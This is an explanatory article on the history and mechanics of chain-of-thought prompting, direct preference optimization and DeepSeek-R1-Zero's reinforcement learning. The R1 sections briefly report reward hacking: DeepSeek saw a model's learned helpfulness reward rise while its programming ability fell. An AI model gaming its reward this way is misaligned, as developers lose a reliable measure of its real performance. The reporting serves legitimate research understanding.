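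## Chain-of-thought prompting: an ability already present in existing models

The correction to model size and training data helped only developers who were about to train a new model. Chain-of-thought prompting improves an existing model by changing only the prompt, the text the model continues. Prompts often begin with a few solved examples that show what kind of answer to write. In chain-of-thought prompting, these examples include the working as well as the answer.

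### One problem, two prompts

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the method with a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. The task is to work out how many apples it has now.

In one example, a model is asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The prompt first shows a solved problem about a man who has 5 tennis balls and buys two cans of 3. If the solution gives only the answer, 11, the model says the cafeteria has 27 apples. If the solution first works out that two cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11, the model writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. The worked solution contains no information about the apples and only shows the model that it should write its working before the answer.

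### Why the steps help

A language model does about the same amount of calculation for every token, however hard the question. If its first token has to be the answer, the model must do all the arithmetic in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. The worked answer about the apples has about 50 tokens, so the model makes about 50 passes and does about 50 times as much calculation. Once it has written that 3 apples are left, every later pass can also use that number through attention.

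In *Show Your Work* (2021), Nye, Andreassen and colleagues called this written working a scratchpad. To add 29 and 57, their model writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8. Each step is small enough for a model to manage in one pass. Writing a result down also commits the model to a definite digit, which the researchers hoped would keep small errors from building up.

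A model that gets each of n steps right with probability P gets the whole problem right with probability Pⁿ, so its reliability on each step matters a great deal. *NN Inner Monologue*, a page on the pseudonymous writer Gwern's website, gives the example of a five-step problem. A model that is 90% reliable per step solves it about 59% of the time, and one that is 99% reliable solves it 95% of the time. This may also explain why weak models gain little from writing steps, since at 50% per step they would solve only 3% of such problems.

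Wei and colleagues tested whether the extra calculation is enough by itself. They tried several prompts with LaMDA, Google's 137-billion-parameter model, on GSM8K, a collection of multi-step grade-school math word problems.

| What the examples show | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% |
| A row of dots, then the answer | 6.4% |
| An equation, then the answer | 5.4% |
| The answer, then the working | 6.1% |
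| The working, then the answer | 14.3% |

The dots gave the model more passes but didn't improve its answers, so the content of the steps matters. This doesn't show that extra passes are useless, though, because a model that has never trained on rows of dots may not be able to use them. Writing the reasoning after the answer didn't help either, which counts against the idea that the examples work only by activating relevant knowledge. Equations did help on easier problem sets, where a question translates into a single formula.

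Although the steps help so much, models don't write them unprompted. Gwern guesses that this is because people rarely show their working in ordinary text, so a model trained to imitate that text answers immediately.

### From a text adventure to research papers

Researchers had trained models to write out their working since at least 2017, when Ling and colleagues did so for algebra problems. Getting the same behavior from a prompt required a much stronger model. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 (Marginal Revolution, *gpt 3 etc*, 2020), and many people first tried it through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game.

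| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes GPT-3 |
| July 2020 | Hobbyists lead GPT-3 through arithmetic step by step |
| Early 2021 | Reynolds and McDonell publish a prompt that asks for steps, without measuring its effect across tasks |
| November 2021 | Nye and colleagues publish scratchpads |
| January 2022 | Wei and colleagues publish chain-of-thought prompting |
| May 2022 | Kojima and colleagues get similar behavior with one sentence |

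The July date comes from *NN Inner Monologue*, which Gwern, one of the enthusiasts, wrote later. According to Gwern, users found that GPT-3 failed at simple multiplication but could often do it if they invented a dialogue in which a character solved the problem in steps. Posts from the time support this account, but they describe something less reliable than the later method. On July 17, Gwern (2020) wrote on Twitter that when GPT-3 seemed to fail, a different prompt or different settings nearly always worked eventually.

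A LessWrong post, *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly*, probably from the same month, describes an attempt to make GPT-3 add up a list of numbers. The writer used two conversations, one to pick out the next number and the other to keep the running total. This worked after some errors and repeated attempts, and the writer admitted almost giving up several times. One reader tried a similar prompt and got nothing useful. Another warned that people would tend to share examples in which it was hard to tell how much of the work the human had done.

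AI Dungeon was also an imperfect guide to what GPT-3 could do. The game's creator explained on August 2 that the first reply to any custom prompt came from the older GPT-2, to stop people from using the game to get around OpenAI's paid service (nickwalton00, 2020). The company had also given its version of GPT-3 extra training for the game.

The 4chan hobbyists showed that an existing model could reason step by step without new training. They did not show how often this worked, or whether it worked without a person guiding each step. Gwern's *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* lists a 2026 article by Reisner headlined "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning", but "invented" is too strong, given the work since 2017.

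### What the experiments found

Nye and colleagues mostly trained their models to use scratchpads, but they also tested prompting without training. With four examples in the prompt, a model of 137 billion parameters evaluated 20.1% of polynomials correctly with a scratchpad and 8.8% without one. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the task scored 50.7% with a scratchpad and 31.8% without. Scratchpads lowered accuracy for a model trained on only 374 programming tasks, which predicted the output of real programs correctly 5% of the time with a scratchpad and 10% without.

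Wei and colleagues showed that prompting was enough for a much wider range of problems. They wrote eight examples by hand and used them for nearly all their arithmetic tests. The table gives their GSM8K scores.

| Model | Parameters | Answer only | With worked steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 family | 350 million | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
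| | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The researchers added PaLM, a later Google model, in a revision of the paper. PaLM's best score slightly beat the previous record of 55%, which OpenAI had set by training GPT-3 on worked solutions and using a second model to check its answers.

With chain-of-thought prompting, small models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than when they answered directly. Wei and colleagues put the threshold for a benefit at about 100 billion parameters, but the 62-billion-parameter PaLM tripled its score. That model still made elementary mistakes. When asked how many 6-inch pieces a 4-foot wire makes, it multiplied 4 by 6. The largest PaLM converted feet to inches first and got 8.

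The gain also depended on the problem. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the largest GPT-3 model's score from 90.9% to 88.8% on single-step questions, but raised it from 33.8% to 91.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step problems. On a test of common-sense knowledge, the score fell from 79.5% to 73.5%. The wording of the examples mattered less for arithmetic than for reversing a list of five items. When three people wrote the arithmetic working in their own styles, LaMDA's score on GSM8K stayed between 14.3% and 17.6%. On the list task, two team members could not write a prompt that worked, while a third wrote one that let the model solve it perfectly.

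In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) dropped the examples. They put "Let's think step by step" at the start of the answer, let the model continue, and then used a second prompt to extract its final answer. On MultiArith, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, solved 17.7% of the problems without the sentence and 78.7% with it. Its GSM8K score roughly quadrupled, from 10.4% to 40.7%. Eight worked examples gave higher scores, 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K.

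They also compared sixteen phrases on MultiArith. "Let's think" alone gave 57.5%, while "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%, both close to the score with no phrase. Adding arbitrary text was therefore not enough, and the phrase had to encourage reasoning.

Some of the other gains were less solid. On StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions that need several facts, nearly all the apparent gain came from the wording that asked for the final answer. The score rose from 12.7% to 54.8% with reasoning, but changing only that wording raised the score without reasoning to 54.3%. The same change hardly affected the result on MultiArith, where reasoning still added 57 percentage points.

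### A free gain, for those with a large enough model

Chain-of-thought prompting can mostly be described as a gain that needed no training. Wei and colleagues did not change the parameters of the models they tested. The highest GPT-3 scores do come from text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further on data up to June 2021, so those scores are higher than hobbyists could have achieved in 2020. But Kojima and colleagues report that the original GPT-3 also improved substantially, and PaLM, which had not been trained to follow instructions, gained 39 percentage points on GSM8K.

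Testing the idea cost almost nothing. Running a 175-billion-parameter model on 1,000 problems, with 1,100 tokens per problem for the examples, question and answer, would take about 3.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or roughly $5 of computing at the price assumed earlier for GPT-3. The real bill might be several times higher, because generating text uses chips less efficiently than training. Training GPT-3 took nearly a million times as much computation as this test would.

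Few people had access to such a model. In 2020, those who did were mainly OpenAI's staff, the users it admitted to its service and, with the limits above, players of AI Dungeon. Google also had one by late 2021, when Nye and colleagues used it. Outside researchers could test prompts through OpenAI's service. Kojima and colleagues ran most of their GPT-3 experiments there in about two months.

Users found the trick within about two months of GPT-3's publication. The delay from then to publication depends on what counts as publishing the idea. Reynolds and McDonell published a step-by-step prompt roughly half a year after users found the trick, Nye and colleagues measured the effect on a few tasks after 16 months, and Wei and colleagues showed that it was general after 18 months, which was 20 months after GPT-3 appeared.

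This long second delay is harder to excuse than the first, because companies had suitable models, the test cost a few dollars, and anyone could read the hobbyists' posts. The best defense is that the gain had little commercial value at first, since LaMDA failed 86% of the GSM8K problems even with worked steps, too many to be useful to a customer. But a method that doubles a model's score for $5 is valuable to a research laboratory, because it shows what to try next. Unless the laboratories were already using chain-of-thought prompting privately, they missed this gain for much of 2021.

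### What the prompt adds today

Better wording raised scores only slightly further. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) describes an automated search for an improved phrase. The phrase it found raised text-davinci-002's score from 78.7% to 82.0% on MultiArith and from 40.7% to 43.0% on GSM8K.

By 2024 even the original gain had mostly disappeared. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) repeated the experiment with newer models. With the results from all the models combined, the largest improvement on any test was 2.78%, on a collection of arithmetic tasks, and it was not statistically significant. One likely reason is that developers had begun to train models on worked reasoning, a practice that *NN Inner Monologue* describes as standard by 2023, so newer models often write out steps without being asked. That can't be the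 whole explanation, because the prompt didn't help significantly even where it made answers longer. The newer models may also have needed the steps less on these questions.

Prompting does not help much more on harder questions. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier work found no consistent benefit from chain-of-thought prompting on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions. In *D-COT* (2026), a custom prompt raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, from 43.0% to 45.1% on GPQA Diamond, mostly because the model gave readable answers more often. When the researchers credited every unreadable answer with the 25% expected from guessing, the gain shrank to 0.4 points. Training the same model to reason in a more disciplined way raised its score to 52.8% with the ordinary prompt and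 cut the average answer from 5,875 tokens to 2,772.

Asking for still more steps may therefore only increase the cost. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) measured the length of reasoning models' output on GPQA Diamond. On questions of medium difficulty, DeepSeek's R1 averaged about 10,900 tokens when it was right and 16,000 when it was wrong. On the hardest questions, the two averages were equal. Long reasoning may be a sign that the model is struggling rather than the cause of its errors, but these figures give no reason to expect that more reasoning would help.

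The steps themselves are still essential. A 2026 study by Woodruff and colleagues, also listed in Gwern's directory, estimated that frontier models without written reasoning reach their limit at problems about three minutes long, which they solve half the time.

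## Direct preference optimization: removing steps from post-training

Unlike chain-of-thought prompting, direct preference optimization (DPO) changes a model's parameters. It trains models on human preferences with a much shorter procedure than developers had been using. Six researchers at Stanford University published it in May 2023. They derived it mostly through algebra and tested it on models that a university could afford to train.

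### The procedure in 2022

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model toward the kind of answer people prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. For another set of 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine model-written answers to each prompt, so each ranking gave between six and 36 pairwise comparisons.

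OpenAI used these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score r. The training relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If response A scores one point higher than response B, the predicted chance that a contractor prefers A is 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the contractors' choices as well as possible.

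In the last stage, the language model writes answers to new prompts and the reward model scores them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then makes high-scoring answers more probable, in small steps that help keep training stable. This requires four networks in memory:

- the model in training, with 175 billion parameters in OpenAI's largest version
- a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, called the reference model, also with 175 billion
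- the reward model, with 6 billion
- a value network, which starts as a copy of the reward model and predicts the score an answer will get, so that PPO can tell whether the answer did better than expected

The reference model is needed because a reward model is reliable only for answers similar to the ones people compared. Without a restraint, the language model could learn to produce strange text that happens to score well. The program therefore subtracts from the score a penalty that grows as the language model's probabilities move away from the reference model's.

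Users got much better answers. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and they preferred even a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3. The PPO stage took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3, and would cost about $75,000 at the price assumed earlier for GPT-3. Fine-tuning and PPO together took 1.8% of the pretraining compute, which is more than the 0.31% that Davidson and colleagues give but still very little.

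However, the procedure was hard to get right. OpenAI found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, and that PPO lowered scores on several standard tests unless training also included ordinary pretraining text.

### From reward to loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same goal as RLHF. For a given prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the model in training gives to an answer y, and q(y) the probability that the reference model gives to it. RLHF tries to maximize the average, over answers the model writes, of

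r(y) − β × ln[p(y) / q(y)]

The second term is the penalty for drifting, and β sets its strength. The best possible model is

p′(y) = q(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The optimum, p′, is found by raising the reference model's probabilities for high-scoring answers, then dividing all the probabilities by a number Z so that they add up to one. Written in terms of p′, the goal is β ln Z minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and p′, which measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. Z does not depend on p, and the divergence is zero if p and p′ are identical and positive otherwise, so the goal is greatest when p equals p′.

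Earlier work on reinforcement learning, some of it from 2007, contained this solution. The solution was hard to use because Z is a sum over every possible answer, and with GPT-3's vocabulary there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers of 100 tokens.

Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around to express the reward in terms of the model:

r(y) = β × ln[p′(y) / q(y)] + β × ln Z

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both have the same Z, and it cancels. The model's own probabilities can therefore replace the reward model's scores. If A is the answer people preferred and B the one they rejected, the loss for the pair is

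Loss = −ln σ(β × ln[p(A)/q(A)] − β × ln[p(B)/q(B)])

A developer can minimize the direct preference optimization loss with the same kind of program used for supervised fine-tuning. Training requires no separate reward model or value network, and the model does not have to generate any answers during training.

Suppose β is 0.1, the default used by Rafailov and colleagues. The table gives the natural logarithms of the probabilities for one pair of answers.

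| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, and the model before training | −42 | −40 | 0.693 |
| After training, first possibility | −38 | −46 | 0.313 |
| After training, second possibility | −45 | −53 | 0.313 |

Before training, the model and the reference assign the same probabilities, so the difference is zero and the loss is −ln 0.5. In the first possible outcome, the preferred answer has gained 4 and the rejected one has lost 6, a difference of 10. Multiplying by β gives 1, σ(1) is 0.731, and the loss is 0.313. The next update also shrinks to about 54% of its initial size because the model now ranks this pair correctly. Pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly produce larger updates.

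This weighting proved important. When Rafailov and colleagues tried the obvious shortcut of raising the probability of preferred answers and lowering that of rejected ones, the model's summaries of forum posts degenerated into repetitions of the word "when". Anyone who had tried only the shortcut might have concluded that preference training needs reinforcement learning.

### Small experiments and a small bill

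The researchers tested DPO on three tasks. In the first, GPT-2-large had to continue movie reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier chose the preferred continuations, so the true reward was known. Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO got more reward than PPO for any given amount of drift from the starting model, even when PPO could use the true reward.

The second task was to summarize Reddit posts with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. People who compared the two methods' summaries directly chose DPO's 58% of the time, with a margin of error of about six points because there were only 272 responses. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time, compared with 26% for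 PPO's.

For the third task, dialogue, the team trained Pythia-2.8B on 170,000 conversations that Anthropic had published. DPO did about as well as generating 128 answers and keeping the one a reward model scored highest. The comparison with PPO is weak for this task because the team used a publicly available PPO model and could not find a setting in which it beat the base model. That failure mostly reflects the trouble outsiders had with PPO.

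Rafailov and colleagues did not publish the cost of their experiments. A copy of the project's code, *direct preference optimization*, gives timings for training Pythia-2.8B on the dialogue data. On four A100 chips, supervised fine-tuning took about an hour and a half and DPO two hours and 45 minutes, or 17 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for its chips, that comes to $34. If all the experiments together used a hundred times as much computing, they cost about $3,400 plus fees for GPT-4's judgments, surely far less than the researchers' time.

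They also used base models that other groups had trained and preference data, much of which OpenAI and Anthropic had paid for. But the models and data were public, so hundreds of other groups could have run the same experiments.

### Who adopted it

The DPO paper was released on May 29, 2023, and the models that made the method well known came more than four months later, according to Nathan Lambert's *Life after DPO* (2024). In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Lambert explains that people needed until about the fall to find suitable data and settings. Many groups had been struggling to reproduce RLHF, and most open models had only supervised fine-tuning. Zephyr-Beta, from the company Hugging Face, and Tülu 2, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), then showed that DPO worked well in practice. Around the start of 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote in *Outstanding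 Research Without Massive Compute* that the French company Mistral was already using DPO for Mixtral, one of the best open models of the time. Meta used it for Llama 3 later that year.

Much of the later progress came from the data. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) describes how Ai2 built preference pairs for Tülu 3 in 2024. A pool of 22 models wrote answers, GPT-4o judged them, and the best answer to each prompt became the preferred one. Later experiments started with a Tülu 3 model that scored 76.0% on the GSM8K math problems. Fine-tuning it on answers from a weaker 3-billion-parameter Llama model lowered its score to 70.3%, and using answers from a 1-billion-parameter Llama lowered it to 46.4%. But DPO on the same answers, with the larger Llama's as preferred and the smaller one's as rejected, raised the original model's score to 81.5%. The difference between two mediocre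 answers can apparently teach a model something that neither answer can teach alone. Ai2 used this approach for Olmo 3 in late 2025.

### The case against DPO

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tuned PPO carefully and found that it beat DPO on every task they tried, from dialogue to programming. This doesn't necessarily contradict the original results, because Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with the PPO that a small team could get working. For most outsiders, that was the relevant comparison, though a company with experts in reinforcement learning could get better results from PPO.

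PPO probably has an advantage partly because it learns from answers the model writes during training, while DPO learns from a fixed set. If the model develops a new bad habit during DPO, the data may not contain a pair that penalizes it. Developers can reduce this problem by including the model's own answers in the data, or by alternating between generating new answers and training on them, though both bring back some of the complexity that DPO removed.

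The last row of the table above shows another weakness. The preferred answer has become about 20 times less probable, but the loss is just as low as in the row before because the rejected answer has fallen even further. The lost probability must shift to other answers, which may be ones nobody compared. Lambert shows this in a real training run of a small Olmo model. Researchers have proposed many variants of DPO that change the loss, but he thinks the choice of variant matters far less than the base model and the data.

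*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) questions whether PPO was necessary. PPO's complexity helps when a model starts out acting almost at random, but a fine-tuned language model already writes sensible answers. The researchers returned to REINFORCE, a 1992 method that multiplies each update by the answer's reward minus a baseline. In their version, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and the baseline for each is the average reward of the others. If four answers score 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, the baseline for the best one is 0.37, so training raises its probability in proportion to 0.53. The score of 0.5 equals the average of the other three, so that answer adds nothing to the update. The method needs no value network, and in their tests it did better than both PPO and DPO. Group-relative policy optimization, which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning models, also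 replaces the value network with a comparison of answers to the same prompt.

This result is more awkward for the large laboratories than DPO is. REINFORCE was standard material in reinforcement learning, and a team with a working PPO program could have tested it by removing parts. Yet the published comparison with PPO came about two years after InstructGPT. Some laboratories may have switched to REINFORCE privately.

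### Did the laboratories have a reason to look?

DPO does not meet the cutoff for a high-impact idea, a compute-equivalent gain of 3. Removing OpenAI's PPO stage would have saved less than 2% of the combined compute for pretraining and post-training, a gain of about 1.02. Even within post-training, DPO saves only a modest amount of arithmetic, needing about 8N operations per token (6N for training and 2N for the reference model) compared with about 10N for reinforcement learning. The practical difference is larger because reinforcement learning generates answers one token at a time, which uses chips inefficiently.

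The memory savings depend on the sizes of the networks. OpenAI's four networks had 362 billion parameters in total, and dropping the reward model and value network would have left 350 billion. A fixed dataset allows a much bigger saving. Ai2's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* describes how the program calculates the reference model's probabilities once, stores them, and removes that model from memory before training begins.

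DPO mainly saved engineering work. This helped universities and startups a lot, since they might otherwise have had no preference training, but it helped much less at a company that already had PPO running. If Xu and colleagues are right, switching would also have made that company's models somewhat worse. OpenAI knew that simpler methods might give even better results, since Ouyang and colleagues suggested this in 2022, but it had little to gain from DPO.

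The delay before DPO is weak evidence that the idea was neglected. It was probably feasible by 2019, when GPT-2 was available and OpenAI first trained language models on human preferences, so it could have been found more than three years earlier. But few people outside the large laboratories cared about the problem until InstructGPT showed the value of solving it in March 2022, and DPO followed 14 months later. Other researchers were also looking for alternatives to OpenAI's procedure. *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (2023), published three months before DPO, proposed one in which the developer changes the instruction to fit the answer the model gave.

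### Use in 2025 and 2026

DPO has become a routine tool. In April 2025, the cloud company Together AI added it to a service that lets customers fine-tune models (*Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025). Besides Olmo 3, Lambert lists Hugging Face's SmolLM 3, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and Liquid AI's LFM2 among the models that used DPO or a similar method in the second half of 2025.

He hears little about DPO from the developers of the strongest models. He thinks this is because DPO leads to a good model but not the best one, and most laboratories have enough engineers to use methods that can produce better models. Some developers now use DPO as a middle step. Liquid AI, for instance, trained LFM2 with a version of DPO and then finished with reinforcement learning on answers that a program could check.

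## Reinforcement learning on checkable answers: DeepSeek-R1-Zero and its precursors

Preference training needs a person, or another model, to judge which answer is better. In mathematics and programming, a simple program can score an answer by comparing the final result with the known one or by running the code on test cases. Researchers call this score a verifiable reward. In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1-Zero, trained from V3's base model using verifiable rewards and no worked solutions from people. R1-Zero did almost as well on competition mathematics as o1, the reasoning model OpenAI had introduced four months earlier.

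### The recipe

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, deliberately skipped supervised fine-tuning. They suspected that human solutions would limit the model to human ways of solving a problem. Their training repeats four steps:

1. Pick 32 problems with known answers and put each into a template that asks for reasoning first and then an answer.
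2. Have the model write 16 solutions to each problem, choosing tokens partly at random so that the solutions differ.
3. Score every solution with fixed rules.
4. Make solutions that scored above the average for their problem more probable, and those below it less probable.

R1-Zero went through 10,400 of these updates, which used about 5.3 million solutions.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the same paper, describes a training set of 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 problems from programming contests, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program can't easily tell whether a proof is correct. A right answer in mathematics earns 1 and a wrong one 0. A second reward, with equal weight, goes to solutions that put the reasoning and the answer between the correct markers. Neither reward depends on the quality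 of the reasoning, so a solution that reaches the right number by bad logic can still get full marks.

DeepSeek did not use a learned reward model for these problems because a model in training can exploit the reward model's flaws, which is known as reward hacking. DeepSeek saw this when it trained a model with a learned reward for helpfulness. The reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming problems.

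### Group-relative policy optimization

For step 4, DeepSeek used an algorithm it had introduced in 2024, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). The algorithm gives each solution an advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers the solution's probability:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

Here r_i is the reward for solution i, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the solutions to the same problem.

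Suppose the model writes eight solutions and two are correct. The format reward cancels out if all eight use the markers properly, which leaves two rewards of 1 and six of 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433, so the advantages are

correct: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73

wrong: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

The advantages change with the number of correct solutions:

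| Correct solutions out of eight | Advantage of a correct one | Advantage of a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | no signal | no signal |

A rare success on a hard problem has a large effect on training, and so does a rare failure on an easy one. If all the solutions to a problem get the same score, the model learns nothing from it. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore uses a variant that keeps only groups of solutions with both right and wrong answers.

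The method works poorly with a weak base model because every attempt fails in most groups, which gives no training signal. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, all 16 attempts fail in 85% of groups. R1-Zero started at 15.6% accuracy on one competition, and at that rate all 16 fail in only 7% of groups. Epoch AI thought that most of the difficulty in making this kind of training work was having a good, cheap and fast base model.

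Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, because the program doesn't identify which step led to the right answer. A useless detour in a correct solution gets as much credit as the key idea. But over millions of solutions, useful steps appear more often in the correct ones, so training gradually makes those steps more likely.

Two safeguards keep training stable. The first is needed because the model changes slightly while the program works through a batch of solutions. The program compares each solution's current probability with its probability when the model wrote it, and once the ratio between them passes a set limit, that solution stops moving the model further in the same direction. The second is a small penalty for drifting from a reference model, as in learning from human preferences. DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 updates, which let R1-Zero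 move far from the base model in stages.

GRPO omits PPO's value network, which is usually about as large as the model being trained. The network's predictions are unreliable for long reasoning because the model may abandon its first approach halfway through. DeepSeek compared the two algorithms by using a smaller model on MATH, a set of competition math problems. PPO did much worse than GRPO with a common default setting but came close after careful tuning. GRPO therefore saved memory and reduced the need for tuning, but the choice of algorithm can't explain most of R1-Zero's improvement.

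### Longer solutions and better scores

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a competition for strong high-school students. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common answer from several attempts. V3, which DeepSeek had made from the same base model with ordinary post-training, scored 39.2%.

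The solutions also grew much longer. Epoch AI estimated from DeepSeek's January charts that they averaged about 4,000 tokens over the run and about 8,000 near the end. DeepSeek did not reward length, so longer solutions presumably became more common because they were more often correct. Length and accuracy also jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 updates.

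R1-Zero checked its own work more often as training went on. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "however" became five to seven times as frequent. The word "wait" was rare early in training but became common after about 8,000 updates. DeepSeek presented one such passage as an "aha moment", in which the model stops partway through its algebra and starts again.

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the text used to pretrain V3 contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning. The base model could therefore already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning made the good ones more likely. The pretraining text also included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek denied training R1 on reasoning examples copied from those models. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer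 at Hugging Face who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, could not completely rule out such copying, but he thought that, given other teams' replications, it was not needed to explain R1's reasoning.

Using more computation on each question does not alone produce the same gain. On 366 competition problems from 2024, the later model R1 solved 61.8%, using an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem, while OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 24.7%, using 711. Letting GPT-4o try each problem 16 times and taking the most common answer used more tokens than R1 but barely helped, because each attempt started from scratch, whereas R1 could build on its earlier steps and correct them.

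R1's scores also remained high on problems released after its training. It solved 75% of the 2025 AIME problems, compared with 80% for o1.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was a poor product. It mixed English and Chinese in the same solution, and its reasoning was hard to read. It scored 46.6% on IF-Eval, which tests how well a model follows instructions about format, while V3 scored 86.1%. It also did badly at writing and general conversation.

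DeepSeek therefore went back to the base model and trained R1 in four stages. Guo and colleagues report scores after each stage, including on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judging model rates the tested model's answer above a standard one.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| Fine-tuning on a few thousand readable solutions | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
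| Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

The readable solutions in the first stage came largely from R1-Zero. DeepSeek kept those with correct answers, which people and V3 then rewrote in a more natural style. In the second stage, DeepSeek reduced language mixing by adding a reward for the share of words in the intended language. For the third stage, the second-stage model wrote about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, and DeepSeek added 200,000 on other subjects, such as writing and translation.

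The last stage used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, but only in the final 400 of its 1,700 updates, because longer training with them risked reward hacking. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) argues that these rewards were usable only because the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid.

The extra stages did little for reasoning. R1 beat R1-Zero by only two percentage points on AIME and scored lower on GPQA Diamond's science questions, 71.5% to 75.8%. The stages helped more with programming, and the largest gains were in following instructions and pleasing users.

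### What the training cost

DeepSeek's January paper did not give a cost. The version published in *Nature* in September 2025 included one in its supplementary material, based on a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Work | Chips and time | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 chips for 198 hours | 101,376 | $202,752 |
| Data for fine-tuning | | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 chips for 80 hours | 40,960 | $81,920 |
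| Total | | 147,336 | $294,672 |

DeepSeek rounds the hours to the nearest thousand and calculates a cost of $294,000. It writes the number of chips as 64*8, which becomes 648 if the asterisk is lost in copying, but only 512 matches the reported hours. A Reuters story on CTV News gives the total training time as 80 hours, which would have cost only about $82,000 and leaves out the 198 hours for R1-Zero.

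The total excludes the base model. Adding V3's $5.576 million brings the cost to about $5.9 million, of which the reasoning training accounts for 5%. The original total also excludes preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, failed trials and the pay of the people who edited the data. Like V3's figure, it covers only the final runs.

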